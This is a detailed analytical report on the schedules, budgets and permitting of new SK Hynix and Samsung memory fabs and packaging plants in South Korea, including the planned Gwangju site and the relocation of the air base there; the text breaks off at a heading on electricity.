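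M17 has a head start because it can share land, power and water with Cheongju's three existing NAND fabs, M11, M12 and M15. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, gave this as the reason for choosing the city when he presented the plan on 2 July, according to *SK hynix's Kwak No-jeong* (Song, 2026). He also said that the new fab should begin operating in the first half of 2029. The cleanroom is due to open in December 2028, which leaves at most six months to install the machines and start them up. That is less than SK Hynix has allowed for Y1, though the connection to existing production lines may help.

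Until then, SK Hynix has to get more NAND out of its existing fabs. *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026) reports that the company plans for 321-layer flash to make up more than half of its domestic NAND capacity in the fourth quarter of 2026. NAND chips store data in layers built up on the wafer, so more layers mean more storage from the same floor space.

### M15X and P&T7

SK Hynix's board approved M15X in April 2024, with completion due in November 2025. The cleanroom opened a month early, and by January 2026 the company was in the last stages of installing equipment (The Korea Times, *SK hynix confirms $13 bil. packaging fab construction in Cheongju*). In its results of 28 October, the company said M15X would reach full capacity by the end of the year, mainly to make more HBM4 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

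M15X will be full at the end of 2026, but the next fab, Y1, will not ship production wafers until the fourth quarter of 2027. For most of 2027, SK Hynix can therefore raise its DRAM output mainly by switching existing lines to a newer process, known as 1c, which fits more memory on each wafer. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that managers said on the October results call that finer processes are increasingly limited in how much more memory they can get from a wafer.

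P&T7 has to be ready at about the same time as Y1. SK Hynix broke ground on it in April 2026, on the site of a former LG factory in Cheongju, and expects to complete it by the end of 2027. The plant will have about 60,000 square metres of cleanroom on three floors for packaging chips while they are still part of a wafer, and another 90,000 on seven floors for testing wafers. M15X is nearby, so its DRAM will not have to travel far. But M15X will be at full capacity a year before P&T7 is complete, and until then SK Hynix presumably has to stack most of its chips at older plants.

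SK Hynix has also sped up its P&T7 project. *SK Hynix speeds P&T7 cleanroom rollout, keeps overall budget at KRW19 trillion* (Wang, 2026) reports that the board approved 7.09 trillion won ($4.83 billion) on 22 July. The spending period in the notice starts in November 2025, so this is probably the total approved so far rather than an addition to an earlier sum. The English version of the Financial News report puts both figures ten times too low, at 709 billion won approved and a budget of 1.9 trillion won. The same report gives the approved sum as 5.88% of SK Hynix's equity, which fits only the larger figure.

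### Approved and announced spending

The approvals for Y1, Y2, M17 and P&T7 total 92.4 trillion won, or 8.4% of the 1,100 trillion. The board has approved only about a third of P&T7's 19 trillion won budget, and counting all of it would raise the total to about 104 trillion, or 9.5%. The total excludes M15X because the June plan for Cheongju covers only M17 and packaging.

The share is 26% at Cheongju, 11% at Yongin and zero in the southwest, where SK Hynix plans two more fabs.

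SK Hynix may be committed to a fab even when its board has approved only a small share of the cost. M17 is the clearest example, because the company has given both a full cost and an approved sum for it. The approval covers 24% of the 80 trillion won. The share at M15X was about the same, and both are close to the industry's usual split between buildings and machines. Almost all of the 61 trillion won not yet approved for M17 is therefore probably for machines and fitting out later cleanrooms.

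The board approved about 28 million won (roughly $20,000) per square metre of floor area at M17 and 31 million at Y2. DRAM and NAND need different machines, so such similar costs also suggest that the board was approving money mostly for buildings in both cases, as it was for Y1.

As a rough guide, if the sums approved for Y1 and Y2 are 24% of the fabs' eventual cost, as at M17, the two would need about 277 trillion won in total. That would leave 323 trillion won of the Yongin plan for Y3 and Y4, a plausible amount for two more fabs of the same kind.

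| Site | Announced | Approved | Still to come for approved projects (estimate) | For fabs without approval (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yongin | 600 trillion won | 66.2 trillion | 211 trillion | 323 trillion |
| Cheongju | 100 trillion won | 26.2 trillion | 74 trillion | None |
| Southwest | 400 trillion won | None | None | 400 trillion |
| Total | 1,100 trillion won | 92.4 trillion | 285 trillion | 723 trillion |

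On this estimate, equipment and other later costs at the approved projects account for about 28% of the gap between announced and approved spending. The other 72% is for fabs the board has not voted on. The 28% figure is not very sensitive to the assumed ratio of building costs to total costs. It would be 34% if buildings were 20% of the cost of the Yongin fabs, and 23% if they were 30%. The figure could be somewhat too high, since Y2's budget includes offices and laboratories that don't need chipmaking machines.

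### The October results and the machines still to buy

SK Hynix did not change the opening dates for its approved fabs when it reported its third-quarter results. On the results call, managers repeated that they would avoid overbuilding by matching cleanrooms and machines to demand, but said they would put up the frames of new fabs sooner, including those at Yongin and M17, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*. The August approvals in effect give SK Hynix an option to expand. It pays about a quarter of the cost early, and if demand holds up, it can add production years sooner than a company that has yet to build.

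SK Hynix is buying equipment for now, and it expects capital spending to rise substantially in 2027, partly to equip Y1 and partly to buy machines for newer processes. Customers have signed long-term contracts, backed in part by deposits, for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, so it has good reason to fill at least the first cleanroom. The contracts are weaker evidence of demand for Y2 and M17, which will produce little or nothing before 2029.

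A lack of money is unlikely to delay the approved buildings. At the end of September, SK Hynix had 98.7 trillion won (about $74 billion) more in cash than in debt. That exceeds the 92.4 trillion won its board has approved for all four projects, part of which the company has already spent. Its share sale in the United States raised $26.5 billion before fees, according to SK Hynix's *Prospectus* (2026), slightly less than the company had expected a few days earlier. It also plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, more than the total approved for the projects.

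The machines are a larger expense. The 285 trillion won still to be spent on the approved projects equals more than nine months of operating profit, before tax, at the record rate of July to September. SK Hynix could afford that over several years if memory prices stayed near their present level. If prices fell sharply, it would probably still complete the buildings, but it could leave some of the cleanrooms empty.

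## What Samsung is building at Pyeongtaek, Yongin and Onyang

Samsung has told investors much less about its new plants than SK Hynix has about its own. Samsung's June disclosure lists a single sum for Yongin and all its existing chip complexes, and no board vote, so it can't be used to check reports about any one building. The evidence for those reports comes from suppliers' contracts, permits, the public bodies that prepare the land, and press coverage from the sites. Several widely repeated claims about Pyeongtaek come from one Korean publication, Sisa Journal.

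Samsung is building a fab called P5 at Pyeongtaek and an HBM packaging plant at Onyang. At Yongin it is still waiting for land. None of these new plants is likely to add output before 2028.

| Project | Product | Position in early December 2026 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5, Pyeongtaek | DRAM including HBM, possibly other chips | Crews fitting out the first building | Operation in 2028 |
| P5 Fab 2, Pyeongtaek | Probably the same as P5 | Early construction | 2029 or 2030 |
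| Six fabs, Yongin | Memory and chips for other firms; split not announced | Contractor chosen for site work | First fab October 2029, last 2040 |
| Line 5, Onyang | HBM packaging | Foundations | Operation in June 2028 |

### P5, the fab under construction at Pyeongtaek

Work on P5 began in 2022, according to TrendForce's *Samsung to Break Ground on KRW 6T Onyang HBM Fab in Sept* (2026). Samsung then put the fab on hold because the memory market was weak, according to Chen and Kuo's *Samsung revives P5 fab construction for memory supercycle*. In November 2025 its management committee decided to go ahead with the frame and set 2028 as the start of full operations, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung to Invest 450 Trillion Won in Korea Over 5 Years*. This decision is the nearest equivalent to SK Hynix's board approvals, but Samsung did not publish an amount for P5 with it.

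In August 2026 TrendForce relayed a Sisa Journal report that main construction of P5 had begun in July, about six months early, and that the exterior was already complete. The July date is almost certainly wrong for this building. An Asia Business Daily reporter had already seen a massive concrete frame there in February, on a site with an estimated 15,000 to 20,000 workers a day (*Differentiation from Existing Plants with the Introduction of the "Triple Fab"*). 권 (2026), in *삼성 평택 5공장, 10조+α 반도체 장비 발주 임박*, reports that by mid-July the frame was still going up and crews were installing gas and chemical supply systems.

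The date fits the second building, P5 Fab 2, much better. Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*, a hobby site's summary of Korean press reports, describes a decision in May to move the ground-breaking for Fab 2 from early 2027 to July 2026. Sisa Journal, or the English summary of its report, probably gave these dates for the wrong building.

The first building seems to be ahead of schedule, but by less than six months. Samsung had planned to start full-scale cleanroom construction in early 2027 but moved some preliminary work to the fourth quarter of 2026, according to *Samsung speeds up construction of P5 cleanroom for HBM production* (Hornbeck, 2026). *삼성전자 평택 P5 '속도전'…건설 넘어 생산설비 발주 시동* (박, 2026) reports that Samsung has also talked to suppliers about bringing in the main chipmaking machines in May or June 2027 instead of July or August.

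Suppliers' contracts are better evidence than most of these reports because they state a sum and a type of work. 박 lists five contracts for P5. STI and Kolon Global disclosed theirs to the stock exchange on 7 December.

| Month in 2026 | Supplier | Work | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Shinsung E&G | Cleanroom products | 15.6 billion won |
| September | Hanyang ENG | General piping | 148.1 billion won |
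| October | Shinbo | Electrical work in the first building | About 53 billion won |
| December | STI | Equipment, probably for supplying chemicals | 96.5 billion won |
| December | Kolon Global | Tunnel for power cables outside the site | 111 billion won |

The sequence of the contracts fits a building that is nearly ready for machines. A chipmaker usually orders the central chemical supply before the main machines, because the machines can't run without it. STI's contract ends on 5 April 2027, which would leave a month or two before the machines arrive.

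But the contracts total only about 424 billion won (roughly $320 million), less than 1% of P5's expected cost, which the industry put at 60 trillion won or more in February. Most of the money will go on the main machines. 권 reported in July that Samsung was about to order more than 10 trillion won (about $7 billion) of equipment and had chosen most of the suppliers for the first production line. Five months later, 박 expected the main orders to begin in earnest in April or May 2027 at the earliest. Samsung may have placed some orders by then, but it had evidently chosen suppliers without yet buying most of the machines.

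This is also Samsung's stated policy. On its October results call, the company said it would invest early to secure cleanrooms and then bring in equipment in line with demand. Hornbeck calls this approach "Shell First". SK Hynix has much the same policy for its new fabs.

P5 could begin production between January and April 2028, soon after Y1, if it gets its first machines in May or June 2027 and needs eight to ten months after that. SK Hynix has allowed the same interval between opening Y1's first cleanroom and making its first production wafers. A later start is quite possible, since P5's machines and their supply systems still have to pass testing, and the Korean reports that Borecraft summarises put mass production there in late 2028.

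Until then, Samsung has to add capacity in existing buildings. According to TrendForce, it is installing a DRAM line for its latest HBM at P4, the newest working fab at Pyeongtaek, and using idle cleanroom space at Hwaseong for the later steps in making conventional DRAM.

### P5 Fab 2 and the comparison with P1 to P4

Sisa Journal reported that Samsung originally planned to build P5 and Fab 2 one after the other, in 2028 and 2029, but switched to building them in parallel after a government request. Other evidence supports the parallel construction but not the reason given for it. DIGITIMES's *Samsung accelerates Pyeongtaek fab expansion as memory supercycle builds* reported in May that Samsung was moving up the last production line at Pyeongtaek. That was seven weeks before the government presented its plan to speed up fabs, so any request must have come earlier, and the memory shortage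 alone would have been reason enough.

There is firmer evidence that Samsung asked the authorities for help. Edaily's *"하루라도 앞당겨라" 반도체 인허가 드라이브 건 추미애* (2026) reports that Samsung sought an exemption from the industrial complex's floor-area limit so it could build Fab 2, and that on 15 July the governor of Gyeonggi Province, Choo Mi-ae, ordered officials to review the request quickly. The proposed change would raise the limit from 350% of the complex's land area to 490%. The same 1.4-fold increase allowed SK Hynix to enlarge the cleanrooms at Y1. On 20 August the change still needed approval.

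The exemption matters because P5 and Fab 2 are to have three production floors each, while P1 to P4 have two. Samsung had already started on the first building when it made the request. Perhaps the two buildings exceed the old limit only when counted together.

Fab 2 will use the same design as P5, which saves time on drawing and checking plans. Samsung's construction affiliate, Samsung C&T, has also handed work on office buildings to other contractors so it can concentrate on fabs, 박 reports. Fab 2 will start operating in 2029 at the earliest, and possibly in 2030, according to Korean reports summarized by Borecraft.

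Sisa Journal is also the only source for the claim that P5 and Fab 2 together would have about as much capacity as P1 to P4. The number of cleanrooms suggests they would have somewhat less. P4 has four cleanrooms, and each of the new buildings will have six. If P1, P2 and P3 also have four each, the existing fabs have 16 cleanrooms and the new ones will have 12, so each new cleanroom would have to produce a third more than an old one to match the existing capacity.

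Larger or better-arranged floors might make up some of the difference. 권 gives Samsung's target for P5 as at least 50% more capacity than an existing fab. Two such buildings would match at least three existing ones, so the claim is optimistic but not absurd. Borecraft's summary gives a more specific target of about 600,000 wafers a month for the pair. That is more than one and a half times the 385,000 a month that the research firm SemiAnalysis expected Micron to reach by the end of 2026, as cited in Financial News' *Samsung says first fab at Yongin semiconductor plant to begin operations* (2026). The Pyeongtaek figure comes second-hand from a hobby site and covers several kinds of chip, so it is only a rough guide to the project's size.

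The share of this capacity that will go to memory is also uncertain. In February Samsung had not settled the product mix, and Asia Business Daily called it highly likely that P5 would combine HBM with foundry work (making chips to other firms' designs). In July 권 reported that the fab would make advanced DRAM, including HBM. A month later TrendForce relayed a report that the two buildings would make DRAM, NAND and foundry chips. Samsung can postpone part of the decision because the three-floor design allows a different process on each floor. The first floor will very probably make DRAM, since it is so scarce.

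### The six fabs planned at Yongin

Samsung's site at Yongin, the Yongin National Industrial Complex, is separate from SK Hynix's and several years behind it. The state-owned developer Korea Land & Housing Corporation (LH) is preparing 7.78 square kilometres for six fabs. LH chose a consortium led by Daewoo E&C to do the first part of the site work for 868.6 billion won (about $650 million), and expected to sign the contract and start work in October 2026 (Ko, 2026, *Yongin national chip cluster construction begins this month amid compensation, fast-track risks*). The first zone covers 3.45 square kilometres and includes the land for Samsung's first fab.

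The completion date for all six fabs has moved from 2047 to 2040. Sisa Journal and Financial News both reported the change. According to Financial News, the government announced it at the June briefing, and LH is working to the same date.

The construction start date has moved much less. Asia Business Daily's *Where Will Samsung's 500 Trillion and SK's 122 Trillion Complex Investments*, an article on the January 2024 plan, gave 2028 as the start date for the first fab, and LH still aims to have the land ready for Samsung to start by then. Samsung therefore has to save the seven years mainly by building faster and leaving shorter gaps between fabs. If the first fab opens in 2029 and the last in 2040, Samsung will need to open one about every two years, alongside its work at Pyeongtaek and Gwangju.

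In July, the 2029 opening date for the first fab came from unnamed industry sources, as The Next Web's *Samsung pulls its first Yongin chip plant forward to 2029* noted. *용인 과학축제에 펼쳐진 '반도체 도시'…삼성전자 팹 2029년 가동* (박, 2026), an article about Samsung's exhibit at a science festival in Yongin, has since given the company's target as October 2029, about a year earlier than its previous target.

The October 2029 target is hard to reconcile with a construction start in 2028. Even if Samsung began in January, it would have only 21 months. SK Hynix plans to take 32 to 34 months at Y1 to go from groundwork to first production wafers. At that pace, a January 2028 start would give Samsung its first production wafers between September and November 2030, within the old target of the second half of 2030. "Operation" in October 2029 might mean an open cleanroom, or Samsung might start building in 2027. Financial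 News reported in July that a 2029 opening would require structural work to begin in 2027.

#### Land and permits

The government approved the plan for the complex in one year and nine months, which LH says is two years and nine months faster than average. Compensation for landowners began one year and seven months earlier than in previous projects, and LH finished choosing the site contractor about two months ahead of schedule.

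The remaining difficulty is acquiring the land. At a rally in September, an environmental group claimed that more than half the landowners had refused LH's offers. LH disputed this, saying that compensation procedures were complete or close to settlement for 99% of the private land. But that figure measures how far the paperwork has gone, and LH also told Ko that only 43% of owners had accepted its proposals, which supports the group's count.

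The owners who refused want more money and have applied for adjudication, a legal process for setting compensation. This makes them unlikely to be able to stop the project, but LH still has to move homes, livestock and businesses. It also has to complete surveys for buried cultural remains at 27 places on the site. SK Hynix had finished the equivalent work at least ten months before it began groundwork for Y1.

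Samsung already has the power lines, water pipes and roads it needs at Pyeongtaek. At Yongin it depends on land and new power and water networks, and a delay to any of them could leave a finished fab idle, according to 권 (2026), in *전남광주시, 삼성 평택 두 번째 방문…전력·용수가 호남 반도체 변수*.

#### Memory or foundry

The government planned the Yongin complex in 2023 for system semiconductors, which do not include memory, and its official name still refers to them. In February 2026, Asia Business Daily still described the plan as six system-semiconductor fabs. By October, Ko was describing the site as one for both foundry and memory fabs, so the six should not all be counted as memory fabs.

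The change makes commercial sense because memory is in short supply. But as of July, the company had not announced what any of the six fabs would make, so anywhere from none to all of them could produce memory. Most will also come too late to help the government meet its pledge to double memory capacity by 2031.

The cost is just as uncertain. Samsung's exhibit in October used a figure of about 360 trillion won (about $270 billion), the same as in reports from February. That is 60 trillion won per fab, compared with 150 trillion for each of SK Hynix's four. Foundry and memory fabs need different machines, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Samsung's figure is old and leaves out later equipment. SK Hynix's estimate for its Yongin site has risen fivefold since 2024.

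### Onyang line 5

The Onyang plant is smaller than the fabs, but the evidence for it is much clearer. Line 5 will only package HBM, using DRAM chips made elsewhere, although Samsung called it an "HBM Fab" in its June disclosure.

The table below combines figures from *Samsung Electronics breaks ground on new HBM packaging facility in Asan* (Lee, 2026) and *삼성 113조 아산 투자 첫발…온양에 HBM 패키징 5라인* (정, 2026). The latter is based on information from the city of Asan, where the campus is.

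| Item | Onyang line 5 |
|---|---|
| Building cost | 6 trillion won (about $4.5 billion) |
| Equipment cost | 40 trillion won (about $30 billion), in stages |
| Cleanroom | About 31,000 square metres on three floors |
| Floor area of the whole campus | From 270,000 to about 420,000 square metres |
| Final permits | 26 August 2026 |
| Start of work | September 2026 |
| Ground-breaking ceremony | 12 November 2026 |
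| Start of operation | June 2028 |
| New jobs | About 700 |

President Lee attended the ceremony on 12 November, about two months after work had begun. Crews were laying the foundations at the time, according to *이재용 "온양, 최첨단 HBM 거점으로"…공장 가동 1년 앞당긴다* (박, 2026). Line 5 was the first of the government's "mega-projects" to start construction.

Asan says it completed the permits in three months instead of the usual ten or so. In July it set up a team under the deputy mayor with staff from 29 departments, and it handled the factory expansion approval and the building permit at the same time. This is good evidence for the government's claim that it can speed up construction, but Onyang was an easy case. Samsung was adding a line to a campus it already ran, so it needed no new industrial complex and had no landowners to move.

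*Samsung to break ground on Onyang HBM expansion in October* (Wang, 2026) reported in July that the expansion would cost 1.3 trillion won ($884 million) and begin mass production in May 2029. By late August the reported cost was 6 trillion won, though the first figure may have covered only part of the building. The ground-breaking had also moved from October to September. Samsung now plans to open the plant about a year earlier, citing demand for server memory.

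Samsung has assembled and tested ordinary memory chips at Onyang for 35 years, and has done more advanced packaging at its nearby Cheonan campus, according to *'범용 조립'서 'AI 메모리 심장'으로…온양에 모인 삼성의 카드* (이, 2026). Samsung Electronics now plans to spend 60 trillion won (about $45 billion) in the Chungcheong region, including 46 trillion at Onyang, which leaves 14 trillion for Cheonan and anything else in the region. The 144 trillion won in headlines about the ceremony also includes spending by three other Samsung companies on displays, batteries and package substrates.

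#### Why a finished building reveals little about output

The building accounts for only 13% of the 46 trillion won. The table shows what Samsung would have spent with different amounts of equipment installed, assuming output rises in proportion to the number of machines.

| Machines installed | Money spent | Share of the 46 trillion won | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 trillion won | 13% | None |
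| A quarter | 16 trillion won | 35% | About a quarter |
| Half | 26 trillion won | 57% | About half |
| All | 46 trillion won | 100% | Full |

The building would look the same from outside in all four cases. The ceremony, permits and foundations are evidence that Samsung is spending the first 6 trillion won. It plans to spend the other 40 trillion won on machines in stages, and it can buy them more slowly or buy fewer and still finish the building.

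The 40 trillion won equipment budget is also surprisingly large for one packaging line. SK Hynix has budgeted 19 trillion won for all of P&T7, which will have nearly five times as much cleanroom, and expected to spend a little over 20 trillion on M15X, a complete DRAM fab. The 6 trillion won for the Onyang building is easier to explain, because it is about 40 million won per square metre of new floor space, somewhat more than SK Hynix's board approved for Y2. Lee describes the combined 46 trillion as money for HBM "production lines", so the equipment budget probably covers other lines at Onyang too, and perhaps replacement machines over many years.

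If so, the building accounts for more than 13% of the cost of line 5 alone. Buildings usually make up 20% to 30% of a fab's cost, so at that share Samsung would have spent less than a third of the money on an empty building that could not yet produce chips.

#### Packaging capacity needs DRAM wafers

Even a fully equipped line 5 would make no DRAM. Samsung's output of HBM stacks is limited by its supply of DRAM chips or its capacity to stack them, whichever is scarcer. If its fabs supplied enough DRAM for 100 stacks a day and its packaging plants could handle 150, Samsung would make only 100. Taller stacks need more chips, so the DRAM for 100 stacks of 12 chips is enough for only 75 stacks of 16.

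The chips for line 5 will have to come from the HBM line at P4 and, from 2028, probably from P5. The schedules match fairly well, because P5 could produce its first wafers in the months before June 2028. If P5 is late, line 5 can add HBM only by taking DRAM from existing fabs, which would leave less conventional memory for other customers. A delay at Onyang would do less harm, because Samsung could sell P5's output as conventional DRAM, which is also scarce.

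Line 5 will open too late for Samsung's current HBM orders. The company said in October that it had finished negotiating its supply for 2027 and that customers were asking for more. To meet those requests next year, Samsung will need more DRAM from its existing fabs and more stacks from its existing packaging lines.

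## Plans and agreements for the Gwangju site

The four memory fabs in the southwest are the least certain part of the June announcements. Their site, on the edge of Gwangju, is still a working air base. Neither company has reported a board vote to spend money there, and the June 2030 target for starting production is the government's, not theirs. By mid-November Samsung had broken ground at Onyang, but the southwestern project was still in preparation. 안 (2026), in *중부 '착공', 서남 '부지'*, called relocating the air base the project's biggest uncertainty.

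### The four planned fabs

The site covers 8.26 square kilometres. Samsung is to take the southern half and SK Hynix the northern half, with two fabs each, according to local media reports cited in *Chipmakers set to sign agreements for Gwangju facilities amid US tariff pressure* (Nam, 2026). The site has about 2.1 square kilometres per fab, compared with 1.3 at Samsung's Yongin complex, so there is room for suppliers or more fabs. Gwangju officials have talked of up to nine fabs, but neither company has adopted that number, as 권 (2026) points out in *"반도체는 전력만 있으면 끝?"*.

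The companies have said that the fabs will make memory, but they have not announced how much of it would be DRAM or NAND flash, how many wafers the fabs could process, or when construction would start. The planned spending is 200 trillion won per fab, a third more than SK Hynix expects to pay for each fab at Yongin, perhaps because the buildings would be larger or because machines will cost more in the 2030s.

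Regional officials treat the investment decision as not yet made. When SK Hynix executives toured the base on 24 August, the officials said they were preparing land, power and water so they could act as soon as companies decided to invest (한, 2026, *전남광주특별시, SK하이닉스…'광주 군공항 현장' 전격 방문*).

### From the shortlist to the site agreements

Three days before the June briefing, Samsung was moving closer to a site in Gwangju, while SK Hynix was still weighing the surrounding province of South Jeolla against sites overseas, according to *Samsung eyes Gwangju chip site* (Wang, 2026). On 30 June, the day after the briefing, both companies signed a memorandum with five ministries at a convention centre in Gwangju. *삼성·SK, 서남권 896조원 투자…정부·기업 MOU 체결* (안, 2026) gives a total of 896 trillion won in investment for the southwest, including money from other companies such as the chip packager Amkor.

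The government chose the air base on 6 July, at a meeting with company executives. *Gwangju Airport site chosen for southwestern chip hub* (Lee, 2026) reported presidential chief of staff Kang Hoon-sik as saying that the companies considered it the most suitable of the shortlisted sites in the southwest. They cited its level ground, its closeness to the city centre and a high-speed rail station, and its links to roads and ports. This is good evidence that the companies preferred the air base to other land in the region, but little evidence of whether they would have picked the southwest without government encouragement, since every shortlisted site was there.

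Over the summer, SK Hynix pressed for as much land as possible, while Samsung pressed for speed. *SK는 부지·삼성은 속도 각기 다른 전략* (이, 2026) reports that SK Hynix met regional officials nine times between July and September. A Samsung president said in August that the company would start preparing its investment in the southwest much earlier.

The officials hoped to sign a site agreement with SK Hynix in October but did not. On 30 November Nam reported that both companies would sign in the coming weeks, together with the land ministry and the state-owned developer LH. The Korean press had reported no signing by early December.

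#### What the documents require

| Date in 2026 | Document | Parties | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Investment memorandum | Chip companies and five ministries | Sets out plans and government support; such memoranda are normally nonbinding |
| 12 August | Power supply agreement | Samsung, SK Hynix, Korea Electric Power (KEPCO), climate ministry, regional government | KEPCO builds lines and substations; the companies share costs and use the power |
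| 2 December | Air base agreement | Regional government and Muan County | The regional government moves civilian flights and supports local projects; residents still have to vote |
| Not yet signed | Site agreements | Samsung, SK Hynix, land ministry, LH | Nonbinding; allocate land and describe shared infrastructure |

The power agreement sets the most specific duties. Besides what KEPCO and the companies must do, the regional government promised to help with permits, and the climate ministry promised to oversee power policy. Public and private users will split the cost of the first phase according to how much power they use, and the state may cover part of the private share under a special law on semiconductors. But the regional government's account, as reported in *'호남권·용인 반도체 메가프로젝트 전력공급' 협약 체결* (한, 2026), includes no minimum purchase and no penalty for a company that never builds.

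The site agreements will be a framework for later contracts. An industry official told Nam that they were unlikely to include detailed construction schedules or production capacity. Nam argues that the companies would still find it hard to back out, because a ministry and a state corporation will also sign and the documents will allocate land. That pressure would be political, since the agreements are nonbinding and a company could delay its fabs for years without breaking them. The formal land contracts will be a much better sign of commitment.

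### Moving the air base

The base shares its runway with a civilian airport for domestic flights. The long-term plan is to move both to Muan, a coastal county west of Gwangju, but the new military base there is not due until the end of 2032. So in August President Lee ordered the defence ministry to move the base's functions temporarily to other airfields by mid-2028. The candidates include Yecheon, Seosan and Chungju, according to *삼성·SK 호남 반도체…광주 군공항 '이전비용·한미협의·작전공백' 변수* (권, 2026).

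The temporary move lets companies start building before the Muan base exists. The air force would have to operate from borrowed bases for about four and a half years, or longer if the Muan project runs late.

#### The American presence

The United States keeps only about 10 people at Gwangju in peacetime, but American aircraft would use the base in a war if airfields around Seoul became unusable. *Gwangju Air Base transfer deadline weakens Korea's hand with US* (Park, 2026) quotes a government official who said Lee had weakened South Korea's position by announcing a deadline before the talks were over. Defence researchers were also concerned about losing the base's hardened shelters, which protect jets from a first strike, and one researcher saw no clear alternative in place.

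The talks seem to have gone better than these critics feared. The two countries had already spent five years discussing the consolidation of five air bases. Ji (2026), in *Korea, US near deal on military facility relocations, including Gwangju*, reports that national security adviser Wi Sung-lac said on 30 October that they were close to a comprehensive agreement on moving American facilities. He denied that Washington was delaying the move or seeking concessions. After an agreement on principles and procedures, each piece of land would still have to be returned.

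American forces use about 1.7 square kilometres of the base, alone or jointly, an area equal to a fifth of the planned complex. After they return it, the government has to test the soil and clean up any pollution. An adviser to the city of Daegu told a parliamentary forum that this took at least four to five years at former American bases north of Seoul. If the work took as long at Gwangju and the land came back in mid-2028, builders could not start on it until 2032 or 2033. The delay could be shorter or longer, because the pollution at an airfield may be lighter or heavier than at those bases. The government can avoid much of the problem by building the first fab elsewhere on the site.

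#### Muan's price

On 28 August the defence ministry selected the Mangun area of Muan as the candidate site for the new base. Residents still had to vote, the county had to apply formally and the ministry had to make a final decision. 서울신문's *후보지 선정된 '광주 군공항 이전' 사업…'주민투표'만 남았다* (2026) gave about October as the expected date of the vote. It had not taken place by 4 December, when the leader of the ruling party listed it among the steps his party would support. The regional government is therefore very unlikely to meet its July goal of settling the site by the end of the year, which was reported in The Korea Times' *Relocation of Gwangju military airport speeds up for chip cluster* (2026).

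The agreement of 2 December was meant to clear the way for the vote. According to 서 (2026), in *광주특별시-무안군, 군공항 이전부지 빠른 선정 합의*, it covers the three conditions that Muan had set:

- **Civilian flights.** Gwangju's domestic flights will move to Muan's airport by the end of 2027, whatever happens to the military base. Muan's airport first has to resume operations safely.
- **Support for residents.** The package is worth 1 trillion won. The regional government guarantees 640 billion won of it, including solar power projects, and will pay another 150 billion from its own budget over three years from 2028. The remaining 210 billion depends on national funding.
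- **Jobs.** The two governments will seek a national industrial complex for Muan and try to sign up a major company by 2027.

The regional government also agreed to seek a noise buffer of about 3.6 square kilometres around the new base. It must give Muan a detailed plan for the support projects before the county calls the vote, so the vote probably won't happen soon.

The deal makes approval more likely, but it has also encouraged the nearby city of Mokpo to ask for help. Two days later, the city demanded support for surrounding areas and a study of the effects on them, according to 고 (2026), in *목포시·시의회, 군공항 이전에 따른 공동건의문 발표*.

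A "no" vote would not by itself stop work at Gwangju, because the temporary move does not depend on Muan. But it would leave the air force without a permanent replacement, and the defence ministry might be less willing to give up the runway.

### Steps before production

LH began designing the industrial complex on 1 October, after choosing a design contractor in 58 days instead of the usual 107 (나, 2026, *LH, 호남권 반도체산단 설계 착수⋯내년 중순 승인 목표*). It plans to apply for approval by the end of 2026 and hopes to receive it in mid-2027, after other agencies and a central planning committee review the plan.

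| Step | Target | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Site agreement with SK Hynix | October 2026 | No reported signing |
| Application for the industrial complex | End of 2026 | LH preparing the plan |
| Approval of the complex | Mid-2027 | Depends on the application |
| Start of ground works | 2027 | Crews collecting soil for the site |
| Civilian flights to Muan | End of 2027 | Agreed with Muan County |
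| Military functions to other bases | Mid-2028 | Talks with the United States close to agreement |
| First power and water | End of 2028 | Power agreement signed; water sources chosen |
| First chip production | June 2030 | No company start date |
| New Muan base | End of 2032 | Residents yet to vote |

Approval in mid-2027 would come about a year after the government chose the site, compared with one year and nine months for Samsung's complex at Yongin. The state owns most or all of the land at Gwangju, so LH should avoid the disputes with landowners that continue at Yongin.

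The runway's level ground may save less time than Kang suggested in July, because a fab also needs deep foundations. In November trucks were already taking soil from an apartment project in the city to the chip site as fill to reinforce the ground.

The regional government wants to release about 2.1 square kilometres first, a quarter of the site. This part includes land connected with an ammunition depot, and companies could use it before the runway closes. If built as densely as Samsung's Yongin complex, it would hold one fab, with some space left over.

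Staffing plans are the least developed. LH will examine the region's workforce and research institutions in its design study, but neither company has published hiring plans for the fabs. Both will need experienced engineers at Yongin at the same time.

### Whether production can start in June 2030

The government's target covers the first stage of production, not all four fabs. Some reports discuss a much harder goal of bringing four fabs online within four years, which industry experts cited in *Samsung, SK hynix race to make Gwangju memory hub operational* (Chiang, 2026) described as a race against time. Neither company has published a commitment to that schedule.

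SK Hynix's schedules for its other fabs give a rough test of the official target. Based on those schedules, the table shows the latest that construction could start for production to begin by June 2030, and when production would begin if construction started in July 2028, after the air force is due to leave. For Y2, the interval between first cleanroom and first production wafers is assumed to be the same as at Y1.

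| Fab used for comparison | Construction start to first production | Latest start for June 2030 | First production after a July 2028 start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y1, Yongin | 32 to 34 months | August to October 2027 | March to May 2031 |
| Y2, Yongin | 31 to 33 months | September to November 2027 | February to April 2031 |
| M17, Cheongju | 23 to 28 months | February to July 2028 | June to November 2030 |

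M17 is the least suitable comparison because it will share utilities with existing fabs. At the pace of the Yongin fabs, a company would have to start construction at Gwangju within about five months of the complex's approval, while aircraft were still using the runway. That could work only on the land released early. *광주 군공항 이전·반도체 산단 병행 추진…2029년 팹 1차 완공* (장, 2026) describes the August roadmap with the phrase *2029년 팹 1차 완공*, which means completing the first stage of a fab in 2029. That date fits the same schedule.

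Production could therefore start in June 2030, but that leaves almost no time for delays. A 2031 start is more plausible if the approvals and the move go well, and a later one if the company that receives the early land waits for demand. Taiwanese builders have completed very large fabs in about 20 months, so a faster pace is possible. But SK Hynix has not scheduled a new Yongin fab to be built that quickly, and in 2028 both companies will already be building or equipping several fabs elsewhere.

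An industry source told 권 in September that companies could not decide when and how much to invest until the power and water plans were more specific.

### Electricity

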